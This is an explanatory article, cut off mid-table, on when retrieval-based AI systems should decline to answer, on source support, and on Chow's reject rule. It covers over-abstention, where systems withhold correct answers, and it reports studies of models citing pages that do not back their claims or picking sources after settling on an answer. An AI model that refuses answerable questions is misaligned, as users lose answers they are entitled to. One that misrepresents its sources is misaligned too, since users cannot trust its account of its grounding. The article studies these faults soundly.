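# When an AI system should decline to answer, and whether retrieved sources show that an answer is true

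## Declining to answer, and what it means for a source to support an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Many people now ask LLMs factual questions, and some of the answers are wrong. These wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, usually read as smoothly as right ones, so readers can't spot them from the writing alone. One remedy is abstention, in which the system declines to answer when its answer may well be wrong.

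Developers often combine abstention with retrieval, which lets the system look things up. A simple rule would then be for the system to answer when its sources support an answer and decline when they do not. This rule is practical because anyone who has the sources can check for support by reading them, whereas checking whether an answer is true can require investigation beyond the sources. But documents contain mistakes and omissions, so they can support a false answer or fail to support a true one.

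### Search, read, answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual design for a system that looks things up. The system first searches a collection, such as the public web or a company's private files, for passages that look relevant to the user's question. It then combines the question and passages into a single input, the prompt, for the language model. Finally, the model reads the prompt and writes an answer, often with citations that link its statements to the passages. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) treats reading and answering as a single "generation" stage, since one run of the model does both, and notes that a failure can begin in the search, in the generation or where the two meet. Commercial "deep research" products repeat these steps many times. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the fixed pipeline of ordinary RAG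 with agents that plan, search repeatedly and then write a long report with citations.

Besides the passages, the model can draw on its parametric memory, the large store of factual knowledge that training leaves in its parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Commey imagines a system that is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and given a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*. The model replies "William Shakespeare", which is true but cannot have come from the biography.

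None of the three steps makes a system decline, so the developer has to add an abstention policy, most easily in the prompt. Commey's prompt tells the model to use only the provided sources, to cite each claim, and otherwise to reply "I don't know based on the provided sources". In another of Commey's illustrations, a customer asks whether a software company's Business plan includes single sign-on (one login for several services), and the search returns a feature list with shared workspaces and priority support. The model answers yes under a plain prompt, but gives the "I don't know" reply under the stricter one because the list does not mention single sign-on.

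A policy written as an instruction in the prompt is fragile, though. In a small test of 30 document-based cases, Commey added generic rules to the prompt of one model, Qwen 2.5, and the number of replies that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 to 9. Developers can also put the policy outside the prompt. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, suggest checking whether the passages contain enough information before the model writes anything, or estimating the chance of an error and withholding the answer if that chance is too high.

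Researchers disagree about whether a model should answer from parametric memory when the retrieved passages are not enough. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) pose each question twice, once with a passage that contains the key information and once with a minimally altered passage that lacks it. The ideal model answers correctly the first time and abstains the second. A correct answer the second time counts as an error, which they call "internal knowledge leakage". Most of the 39 models they tested leaned towards answering. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) are more permissive and say the model should ideally answer whenever the passages and its own knowledge together are enough. Commey takes the strict view for document-based systems, because users cannot check an answer from memory against the sources and because memory is sometimes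 wrong. That is a good argument if the user wants an answer they can check, but a user who mainly wants the right answer loses something of value when the system withholds a correct one, such as "Shakespeare".

### Abstention, refusal, hedging and clarification

Systems also decline for reasons unrelated to the risk of being wrong. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where a model declines a harmful or disallowed request that it may be able to fulfil, from abstention, where it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. For example, a model refuses when it will not explain how to make a nerve agent, and abstains when it replies "I don't know" to a question about how many people attended a village fair in 1911. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a perfect source would change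 the response. With the 1911 attendance book, the model could answer the question about the fair, but it would still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent if it had a chemistry manual.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query. The reason may lie in the question, which may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know, in the model's knowledge, or in human values, as when a model refuses a harmful request. This definition suits a survey of everything that chatbots decline to do, but it is awkward for a study of error. A refusal on grounds of harm doesn't show whether the answer would have been correct, so including such refusals would muddle a tally of right and wrong answers.

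Hedging falls between answering and declining. Wen and colleagues treat it as partial abstention, giving the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be". They represent the decision as a number from 0 (answer) to 1 (decline), with hedges in between. A hedge still makes a claim that is either right or wrong, so anyone who scores a system has to decide how to count it. Counting hedges as answers seems safer, because otherwise a system could avoid ever being marked wrong by adding "perhaps" to its answers.

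A system can postpone its answer by asking for clarification. If someone asks what sport Mia plays and the system knows of two Mias, it makes sense to ask which one. This works when the user has the missing information, so it doesn't help in the village fair example, where a document is missing.

### Support

Two people can disagree about whether a source supports a given sentence. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In its simplest form, it applies to a statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, and a set of passages *P* that the system supplies with it. The statement is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

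In the running example, a passage gives the Beatles guitarist George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement to be tested is that Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out. No sentence in the passage gives that age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the passage supports the statement. Support therefore covers what a passage implies as well as what it spells out. A statement must also be understandable on its own before anyone can test it. "He was 25 years old" is not, so a judge must first use the conversation to fill in who "he" is and which moment is meant.

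The phrases "generic hearer" and "chosen level of confidence" leave room for judgment, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge hard cases. In one, a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions.

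Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that a yes-or-no label for whether a source supports an answer hides too much. They gave four commercial systems a fictional company report with a total revenue figure of $847.2 million and asked for the revenue in that quarter. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with the words around it, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one rephrased it in a way that treated "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing without saying so. All four replies count as supported, but a careful reader would check the last more closely. The problem is worse for a question such as whether the company is doing well, because no single passage settles what "well" means. A binary label is still useful for counting, as long as readers remember that it covers anything from a verbatim quotation to an inference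 that rests on an unstated assumption.

By design, AIS does not assess whether a statement is factual. Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as a given reference and leave its quality to separate measures. If the passage had misprinted Harrison's year of birth as 1940, the statement that Harrison was 28 when the album appeared would pass the test, and the true statement would fail it.

### Sufficient context

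AIS tests a statement, but a system deciding whether to answer may not have one yet. For that situation, Joren and colleagues introduced the notion of sufficient context. Let *Q* be the question and *C* the context, meaning the text the search returned. The pair (*Q*, *C*) has sufficient context if and only if there is at least one answer *A′* that is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". Among other things, a plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Joren and colleagues add that a context is insufficient when its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or when the question requires specialized knowledge that the context lacks.

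The formal definition given by Joren and colleagues is looser than what they intend, and their examples make it more precise. The context must make an answer definite as well as plausible. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the context states only that Ali lives in Paris, France is plausible, but they class the context as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because no train runs from Texas to France. The context must also supply the links in a chain of reasoning. A statement that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to show that Bob was born there, but it is enough if the context also identifies his mother as Alice and states that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

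A less obvious case is a context in which Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, when the user does not specify which Mia they mean. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it ties each sport to a description, so it contains an answer for either reading of the question. The sentence about Ali gives no description that would distinguish the two cities.

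Sufficiency differs from entailment, which holds when a text implies a particular statement. A test for entailment checks whether the context implies that a given answer *A* answers the question. A test for sufficiency uses only the question and the context. A context that entails some answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context need not entail a particular *A*. For example, when two people share a name, the reference answer in a test set may describe one of them while the context describes the other. The context is then sufficient but doesn't entail the reference answer. This difference matters in practice because a system answering a user's question has no reference answer. It could test its own draft for entailment, but only after writing it.

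For the same reason, the definition does not require the answer to be true. Joren and colleagues state that a sufficient context may contain an incorrect answer, and Rashtchian and Juan, two of the researchers behind the concept, happened to give an example when explaining it to a general audience. Their sample question assumes that the "404" in the web error message comes from a room 404 that once held a database of error messages, and asks which famous laboratory the room was in. Their sample of a sufficient context names CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to Cernipedia's *Room 404*, an entry in CERN's own wiki, the story is a myth. A programmer picked the number arbitrarily, and Robert Cailliau, who designed the error codes with Tim Berners-Lee, has denied any link to a room. The passage still meets the definition because it gives a definite and plausible answer, even though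 the best reply would have been to correct the question.

A working system needs to judge automatically whether a context is sufficient to answer a question, so Joren and colleagues tested several automatic raters. They compared the raters' labels with human labels on 115 cases from four standard question sets, including hard cases where the context mentions a name from the question but doesn't answer it. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, matched the human labels in 93% of cases when its prompt included one worked example, and in 87% without the example. The 93% figure corresponds to eight errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 96%.

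An older model trained to detect entailment, which also received the reference answer, reached 83%. It erred mostly by missing sufficient contexts, as the definitions predict. It found only 73% of them, but it was right 94% of the time when it labelled a context sufficient. The human labellers worked without the reference answers, so the 93% measures agreement about sufficiency, not how often the contexts were right.

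### Supported and correct

Sufficiency relates a text to a question, support relates a text to an answer, and correctness relates an answer to the facts. A model can be given a sufficient text, misread it, and give an answer that the text does not support. An answer can be supported or unsupported, and correct or incorrect, which makes four possible cases. Suppose someone asks when the local pharmacy closes on Saturday, and the system answers "6 p.m." in all four.

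| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The sources support it** | The pharmacy's website lists 6 p.m., and the pharmacy does close at 6. | The website still lists last year's hours. The pharmacy now closes at 4. |
| **The sources do not support it** | The search finds only the pharmacy's address. The pharmacy does close at 6. | The search finds only the pharmacy's address. The pharmacy closes at 4. |

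The CERN answer belongs with the outdated website, as does any answer drawn from misleading context. Misleading context is retrieved text that seems to settle a question but supports a wrong answer. *Romeo and Juliet* belongs with the lucky guess at the bottom left, although the model probably learned that answer in training rather than guessing it. A longer answer can fall into several cells. In another of Commey's examples, a model lists the side effects of aspirin and adds that the drug helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The retrieved text contains three of the answer's four claims, and the fourth is true but doesn't appear in the text.

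While answering, the system can check, with some error, whether the text supports its answer, but it cannot directly check whether the answer is correct. If it declines whenever support is missing, it will withhold some correct answers and still give incorrect ones that the text supports.

Judging an answer by its citation alone makes it easy to choose even the wrong row. The system might answer "6 p.m." and link to the pharmacy's real home page, which gives an address but no opening hours. The answer would then look as if it belonged in the top row, though it doesn't. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this fault from the better-known problem of citing a source that doesn't exist. A check for dead links will catch an invented source, but someone has to read the page to notice that a real source doesn't support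 the answer. The same paper cites results from FACT, a framework that tests whether the linked page supports the claim. The share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Anthropic's Claude with search.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found lower figures, with citation accuracy in the deep-research systems ranging from 40% to 80%. They split each answer into single statements, downloaded the cited pages, and had a language model judge whether each page supported each statement. The model's judgments correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on a sample of 100), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The two sets of results also come from different questions and different judges, but both include enough bad citations that a link alone is weak evidence of support.

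A complete audit would trace a claim to its citation, trace the citation to a passage, and assess whether the source is reliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, no current benchmark covers all of these steps. Existing tests for deep-research systems cover some of the steps.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

Measuring the performance of a system that sometimes declines to answer requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Rashtchian and Juan use both, and a made-up case with ten questions shows why one is not enough.

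Suppose a system would get six of ten questions right if it answered them all. Its sources support six of its ten answers, and five of those six are correct. Of the four unsupported answers, one is correct. If the system answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective accuracy is 60%. If it answers only when its sources support the answer, coverage falls to 60% and selective accuracy rises to five out of six, or 83%. A system that answered only the question with its highest confidence score, and got it right, would have a selective accuracy of 100% at a coverage of 10%.

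A system that knew which of its answers were correct would also answer six questions, for the same coverage of 60%, but it would get all six right. It would reach 100% instead of 83% by declining the supported answer that was wrong and giving the unsupported answer that was right. Declining an answer that would have been right is called over-abstention. By following its sources, the system in the example gave up one correct answer and avoided three wrong ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

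## The decision rule: when declining is better than answering

To judge that trade, a designer has to put wrong answers and missing answers on one scale. Engineers faced the same problem decades before language models, with machines that read printed characters. When a smudged character could be a 1 or a 7, the machine can either guess or pass it to a clerk. Engineers call the second option "rejection", which is another word for abstention. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the rule for when a machine should reject a character.

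### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs *d*, a number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best answer is correct. If the machine answers, it pays 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. If it declines, it pays *d* for certain. Answering is therefore at least as good as declining when

1 − *p* ≤ *d*.

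The machine should answer only if its chance of error is no greater than the cost of rejection divided by the cost of an error. If the clerk's time costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer whenever its chance of error is 20% or less. Hellman and Raviv (1970) pointed out the same year, in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, that only the ratio of the two costs matters.

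Suppose the machine answers whenever its chance of error is at most 30%, and consider a hundred characters that each have exactly a 30% chance of error. Rejecting them would prevent about 30 errors but add 100 rejections. This is better than answering if *d* is below 0.3 and worse if *d* is above it, so the best cut-off is *d* itself.

Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, reaches the same result through a formula of Chow's. Let *r*(*c*) be the share of characters that the machine rejects when it tolerates a chance of error up to *c*, and let *e*(*c*) be the share that it gets wrong. Then

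*e*(*c*) = ∫₀ᶜ *r*(*s*) d*s* − *c* · *r*(*c*).

With this formula, an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates without checking any answers. For example, if the chances of error are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, a cut-off of 25% rejects half the characters. The formula then gives errors on 6.25% of all characters, or 12.5% of those the machine answers. This works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate.

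### The same rule in points

Researchers who test language models usually think in points. Say a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L*, the error penalty. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = (1 + *L*)(*p* − *t*), where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

This is zero when *p* equals *t* and positive when *p* is higher, so *t* is the correctness threshold, the lowest probability of being correct at which answering is worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the penalty along with the question so that the model can apply the threshold.

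The two versions of the rule are equivalent, and *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows how to convert one into the other. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 1 point less, and a wrong answer scores 1 + *L* points less. Dividing both differences by 1 + *L* gives Chow's penalties of 1 for an error and *d* = 1/(1 + *L*) = 1 − *t* for a rejection.

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Equivalent rejection cost *d* | Expected score for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct |
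|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The last column shows one answer under all five penalties. At *L* = 1, the system gains 0.7 on average from being right and loses 0.3 from being wrong, so answering earns 0.4. At *L* = 3, the expected loss grows to 0.9, so answering loses 0.2 and the system should decline, even though the answer and the evidence are the same. With no penalty, even a wild guess does at least as well as declining.

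Whether declining helps also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier option has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so declining can raise the expected score only if *L* exceeds 1. On an open question such as a person's date of birth, the best guess may have a 2% chance, and declining raises the expected score even at a small penalty. Jiang proves a related result for systems that learn from examples both how to sort things into two classes and when to decline. In the worst case, the option to decline cuts the expected loss by a factor of at most two at *L* = 3 and at most five at *L* = 9. The benefit is much smaller for some problems, such as finding an interval with two unknown ends, where it stops growing with the penalty once the examples are plentiful.

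In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), Song, Ward and colleagues applied the rule to AI agents that answer questions by querying a database of intensive-care records. They trained a separate program, Sentinel, to read an agent's work and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. Sentinel then withheld any answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. The strongest agent used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Without Sentinel, it answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those right, for an average score of 0.08 at *L* = 1. With Sentinel, it answered 55% and got 69% of those right, and the score rose to 0.24.

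At *L* = 9 the agent scored −3.02 on its own. Almost none of its answers reached the 90% threshold, so Sentinel withheld nearly all of them and raised the score to about 0.03, the same as declining every question. That score is above zero because the test included a few questions that could not be answered from the database, and declining one of those earned a point.

The extra point also raises the threshold. If *u* is the chance that a question is unanswerable, declining is worth *u* points on average instead of 0, and the system should answer only if *p* is at least (*L* + *u*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and *u* = 0.2, the threshold rises from 75% to 80%. Song and colleagues found that this correction changed none of their scores by more than 0.01, because few unanswerable questions got past an earlier check.

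### A price, a cap or a floor

Many organisations would struggle to say what a declined question costs them. The harm from an error may be an injured patient, while the harm from declining is an hour of a nurse's time, and there is no obvious exchange rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three ways to pose the problem, two of which avoid the exchange rate:

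- Put a price on rejection, as Chow did, and minimize the total expected cost.
- Put a cap on the average error among the answers given, and answer as many questions as possible.
- Put a floor under coverage, and make the average error among the answers given as low as possible.

They prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases. The system answers when the chance of error is below some cut-off and declines when it is above. It may have to answer a randomly chosen fraction of the questions exactly at the cut-off. Intuitively, if a system answered a risky question and declined an equally common safe one, swapping the two would reduce its errors without changing its coverage, so the original strategy couldn't have been the best.

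The cut-off itself does depend on how one poses the problem. Suppose a system receives five equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Chance of error | Coverage if the system answers this kind and all safer ones | Average error among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| B | 4% | 40% | 3% |
| C | 9% | 60% | 5% |
| D | 25% | 80% | 10% |
| E | 40% | 100% | 16% |

A penalty of 0.2 for declining, an error cap of 5% and a coverage floor of 60% each lead the system to answer the A, B and C questions. With an error cap of 7%, it can also answer a third of the D questions, chosen at random.

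A 10% cap on average error lets the system answer all the D questions, even though each of those answers has a 25% chance of being wrong, because the safer answers bring the average down. Franc and colleagues show that, in general, the cut-off for a single answer under such a cap is at or above the cap. So a promise that 90% of answers are correct is much weaker than a promise that every answer has at least a 90% chance of being correct. The second promise corresponds to *L* = 9 and rules out D. In this example, a developer who makes only the first promise has in effect accepted an *L* between 1.5 and 3, perhaps without noticing.

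A cap or a floor also requires less of the system's confidence scores, which only need to rank the questions from safest to riskiest, because the developer can find the cut-off by testing the system on questions with known answers. It wouldn't matter if all the scores were too high by the same amount.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Chow assumed that the machine knows every possible class and all the relevant probabilities. Under that assumption, it has only one reason to decline: two or more answers have probabilities too close to choose between. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls this ambiguity rejection and gives two causes. The input may lack the information needed to decide, as with the smudge, or the model may be too simple to capture the real pattern. More training examples of the same sort don't fix either problem.

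Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a machine trained only on the digits 0 to 9 is given the letter K. Its probabilities for the ten digits must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". If the K looks more like a 4 than like any other digit, the machine may report a 4 with high confidence, and under Chow's rule it will then answer. Dalitz describes this problem with a Greek chant book from 1847, in which the printed symbols are sometimes broken into pieces. A program that classifies each piece separately mistakes it for a whole symbol because it has no category for fragments.

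Many models learn only how likely each answer is for a given input. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a model has no information about how common that kind of input was in training. One remedy is to measure separately how far a new input is from the nearest training examples and decline to answer if the distance is too great. The cutoff is hard to set because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs.

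Developers who estimate a language model's chance of being right face a similar problem, although the model doesn't pick from a fixed list of ten classes and can write "I don't know". If they fitted the estimate on questions about film stars, it may come out at 90% for a question about a provincial tax law, even though they never checked it against results on tax law. The threshold *t* doesn't prevent this error, because the system compares it with a wrong estimate.

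### Searching again

When a case is ambiguous because information is missing, a retrieval system can look for that information, which the character reader could not do. It can therefore answer, decline or search again, and the same arithmetic applies to all three choices.

When *L* = 3, giving the answer that has a 70% chance of being correct is worth −0.2, and declining is worth 0. Suppose that another search lowers the score by 0.05 points, perhaps to account for computing and the user's time. With probability 0.6 it finds evidence that raises the answer's chance of being correct to 95%, and with probability 0.4 it finds evidence that lowers that chance to 32.5%.

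If the chance rises to 95%, the system answers and expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80. If it falls to 32.5%, the system declines and gets 0. The search is therefore worth

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.43,

which beats both answering and declining straight away.

The search helps because the system can answer when the results are favorable and decline when they aren't. It doesn't raise the average chance of being correct, which is still 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 32.5% = 70%. If the system had to answer whatever it found, its expected score would be −0.25, the original −0.2 minus the penalty for searching. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when an AI agent should escalate a task, compares this to a stock option. An option has value even if the stock's expected price tomorrow is the same as its price today, because the holder can let the option lapse.

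A search is therefore wasted if it cannot change the decision. If the best result would raise the system's confidence from 70% to 74% and the worst would lower it to 66%, the system would decline at *L* = 3 either way and lose 0.05 by searching. The example leaves out that a search may also turn up a better answer, which would make searching more attractive. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) isolates that benefit in a setting where the agent can only answer now or retrieve first. It multiplies the agent's accuracy after retrieval by a discount factor, which penalizes retrieval, and the agent should retrieve if the result is at least its accuracy now. With a discount of 0.9 and an accuracy of 75% after retrieval, the result is 67.5%, so the agent should retrieve for a question that it would get right 60% of the time unaided, but not for one that it would get right 70% of the time.

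A system that can search many times needs a rule for when to stop. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that needs a piece of information, which it can search for or request from a person. The benefit of one more search is its chance of success multiplied by the combined saving in fee and waiting time if it succeeds. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed. If the fee for asking is low, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits.

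When a system has low confidence, searching again or asking the user a question may be better than declining. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a controller for retrieval systems that abstains only when the evidence is inadequate and another search is unlikely to fix that. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed confidence threshold with a method that weighs the expected gain from asking the user a question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

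Stating such a rule in a prompt may not be enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely used their own judgments of their search results to decide whether to stop or continue. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly, as did stating a price of 0.05 per search. Some models answered early regardless of what they had found, and all did better when ordinary program code enforced the rule. Several of these models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Still, the results are a reason to put the comparison in code rather than leave it to the model.

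### What the rule assumes

Chow's rule is arithmetic, so any doubt about it concerns its inputs. The rule assumes that we know how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining, that the estimated probability of a correct answer is accurate, and that all wrong answers are equally bad.

Choosing the penalty *L* for a real service is a separate problem and partly a matter of judgment, but a rough value is often good enough. For example, an answer with a 95% chance of being correct is worth giving at any penalty up to 19, so the decision is the same whether *L* is 3 or 9.

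The probability is harder to get right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities themselves contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues call the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, which includes nearly all scores used in practice. They prefer to set the threshold from measured error rates. Their objection to the rule seems too strong, since Song and colleagues used it with some success after correcting their estimates against known results. But it is a good reason not to use a model's reported probabilities uncorrected.

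An inaccurate probability estimate leads to a worse decision only when it falls on the wrong side of *t*. Suppose *L* = 3 and a system estimates its chance of being correct at 80% when the true figure is 65%. It answers, expecting to gain 0.2, but loses 0.4 on average. If it estimates 99% when the true figure is 85%, the error is almost as large, but the system would answer either way, so it loses nothing by the mistake. Even an estimate that only has to fall on the correct side of *t* is not easy to obtain.

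With a single penalty *L*, a pharmacy's closing time that is wrong by five minutes counts the same as a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten. When errors differ in severity, the system should weigh each possible error by its own penalty. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, a 19% chance of a minor error that loses 1 point and a 1% chance of a disastrous error that loses 100, its expected score is 0.80 − 0.19 − 1.00 = −0.39, so the system should decline. With a flat penalty of 3, the expected score would have been 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and the system would have answered. The results of Franc and colleagues cover this more general case, with the expected loss from answering in place of the chance of error.

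### Answering only when the sources support the answer

The policy of answering only when the sources support an answer does not use *L* or *p*, but it can still be the best policy. In the earlier example of ten questions, five of the six supported answers and one of the four unsupported answers were correct. The following total scores for three policies show when answering only with support is best.

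| Policy | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 6 | 2 | −6 | −10 | −30 |
| Answer only when supported | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the sources is the best policy at penalties of 1, 3 and 4. With no penalty, answering everything is better, and at a penalty of 9, answering nothing is better. If the system has only support to go on, a supported answer has a 5 in 6 chance of being correct and an unsupported one has a 1 in 4 chance. Following the sources is therefore optimal when the threshold *t* is between 1/4 and 5/6, which means a penalty *L* between 1/3 and 5. Outside that range, both chances are on the same side of the threshold, so the system should treat supported and unsupported answers alike.

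A system with more information than whether an answer has support must meet a stricter test. For each group of answers it can distinguish, it should answer if the group's accuracy is above *t* and decline if it is below. Suppose that 60 of the answers to a hundred similar questions have support. Half of those rest on official pages and are correct 97% of the time, while the other half rest on undated directories and are correct 69% of the time. Of the 40 unsupported answers, eight concern facts the model learned well in training, and these are correct 95% of the time. At *L* = 3, with a threshold of 75%, answering only when supported scores about 19 points. Declining the directory answers would add about 7 points and giving the eight well-learned answers would add about 6, so the support policy misses about 13 points in total.

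Some systems now apply a numerical threshold to a score for support. *SURE-RAG* (2026) splits a draft answer into claims, compares each claim with each passage and combines the results into a probability that the evidence supports the answer. It then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and answers only if "supported" is the most likely verdict and the score passes a threshold. This resembles Chow's rule, but Chow's threshold applies to the probability that the answer is correct. A developer who wants answers that are at least 75% likely to be correct can't just set the *SURE-RAG* threshold to 0.75, because an outdated answer could score 0.99 if an old web page states it clearly.

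Training can teach a model to make the same substitution. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains a model on the same question with different retrieved texts, teaching it to answer when correct support is present and abstain when it is absent. Only the texts change, so the model learns to decide by whether support is present. By Chow's rule, abstaining without support is right only if removing the text lowers the model's chance of being correct below *t*. Removing it probably does so for a question about an obscure date, but not for one about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

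## Does a supporting source make an answer likely to be true?

A system that answers whenever it has support relies on an inference: a source contains this answer, so the answer is probably correct. People make the same inference whenever they look something up, and it usually serves them well. It rests on four assumptions:

- The passage contains the claim that the answer makes.
- The passage concerns the thing and the time that the user asked about.
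- The author of the passage was likely to be right.
- The system did not pick the passage because it agrees with the answer.

If a source has been correctly judged to support an answer, that guarantees only that the source makes the same claim about the right subject and time period. The claim could still be false, and in practice systems often get even the match between source and answer wrong.

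### How each assumption fails

The cited page may not contain the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an early audit of AI search engines, in which the cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found the same problem in 14 later models that write reports with citations. Twelve of them gave working links more than 94% of the time, and more than 80% of the pages the leading models cited were relevant. But the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page ranged from 24% for OSS-120B, an open model, to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

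A passage can also be accurate but answer a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. The system finds a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and names that film. To test for this error, they rewrote benchmark questions so that the answer changed, added documents containing each rewritten question and its true answer to the search results, and then asked the original question. On one set of web-search questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 65% to 53%, and it gave the rewritten question's answer 23% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell only from 74% to 71%. On another set, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43% to 52%, and in at least one case it used the fact about the rewritten question as a clue. Telling GPT-5 mini to work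 out exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced how often it gave the rewritten question's answer from 21% to 14%.

Even an authoritative site can also support a wrong answer if the page is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results, said yes and cited an article on PayPal's own website. It's hard to think of a more authoritative site for this question, but the article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

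Authors make honest mistakes, as with the myth about CERN's room 404, and some mislead on purpose. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about false claims that had circulated online. When asked about the Russia-Ukraine war, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

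Finally, a system may choose a source, deliberately or not, because it agrees with the system's answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, point out that a study can look convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. In a test on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 could pick out the relevant documents but usually took the details of its answers from elsewhere, and that Claude Opus 4.7 also answered mainly from what it had learned in training. If a model settles on its answer first and adds a source afterwards, the source can't have affected the answer.

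### How much support should raise confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these failures matter. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is correct before anyone looks for support. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that find support, and *b* the share of wrong answers that find it. Then the chance that a supported answer is correct is

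*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 1,000 answers each have a 70% chance of being correct, and sources support 90% of the correct ones, we can expect 630 correct answers with support. The number of wrong answers with support depends on *b*.

| Share of wrong answers that find support (*b*) | Correct answers with support | Wrong answers with support | Chance that a supported answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
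| 10% | 630 | 30 | 95% |
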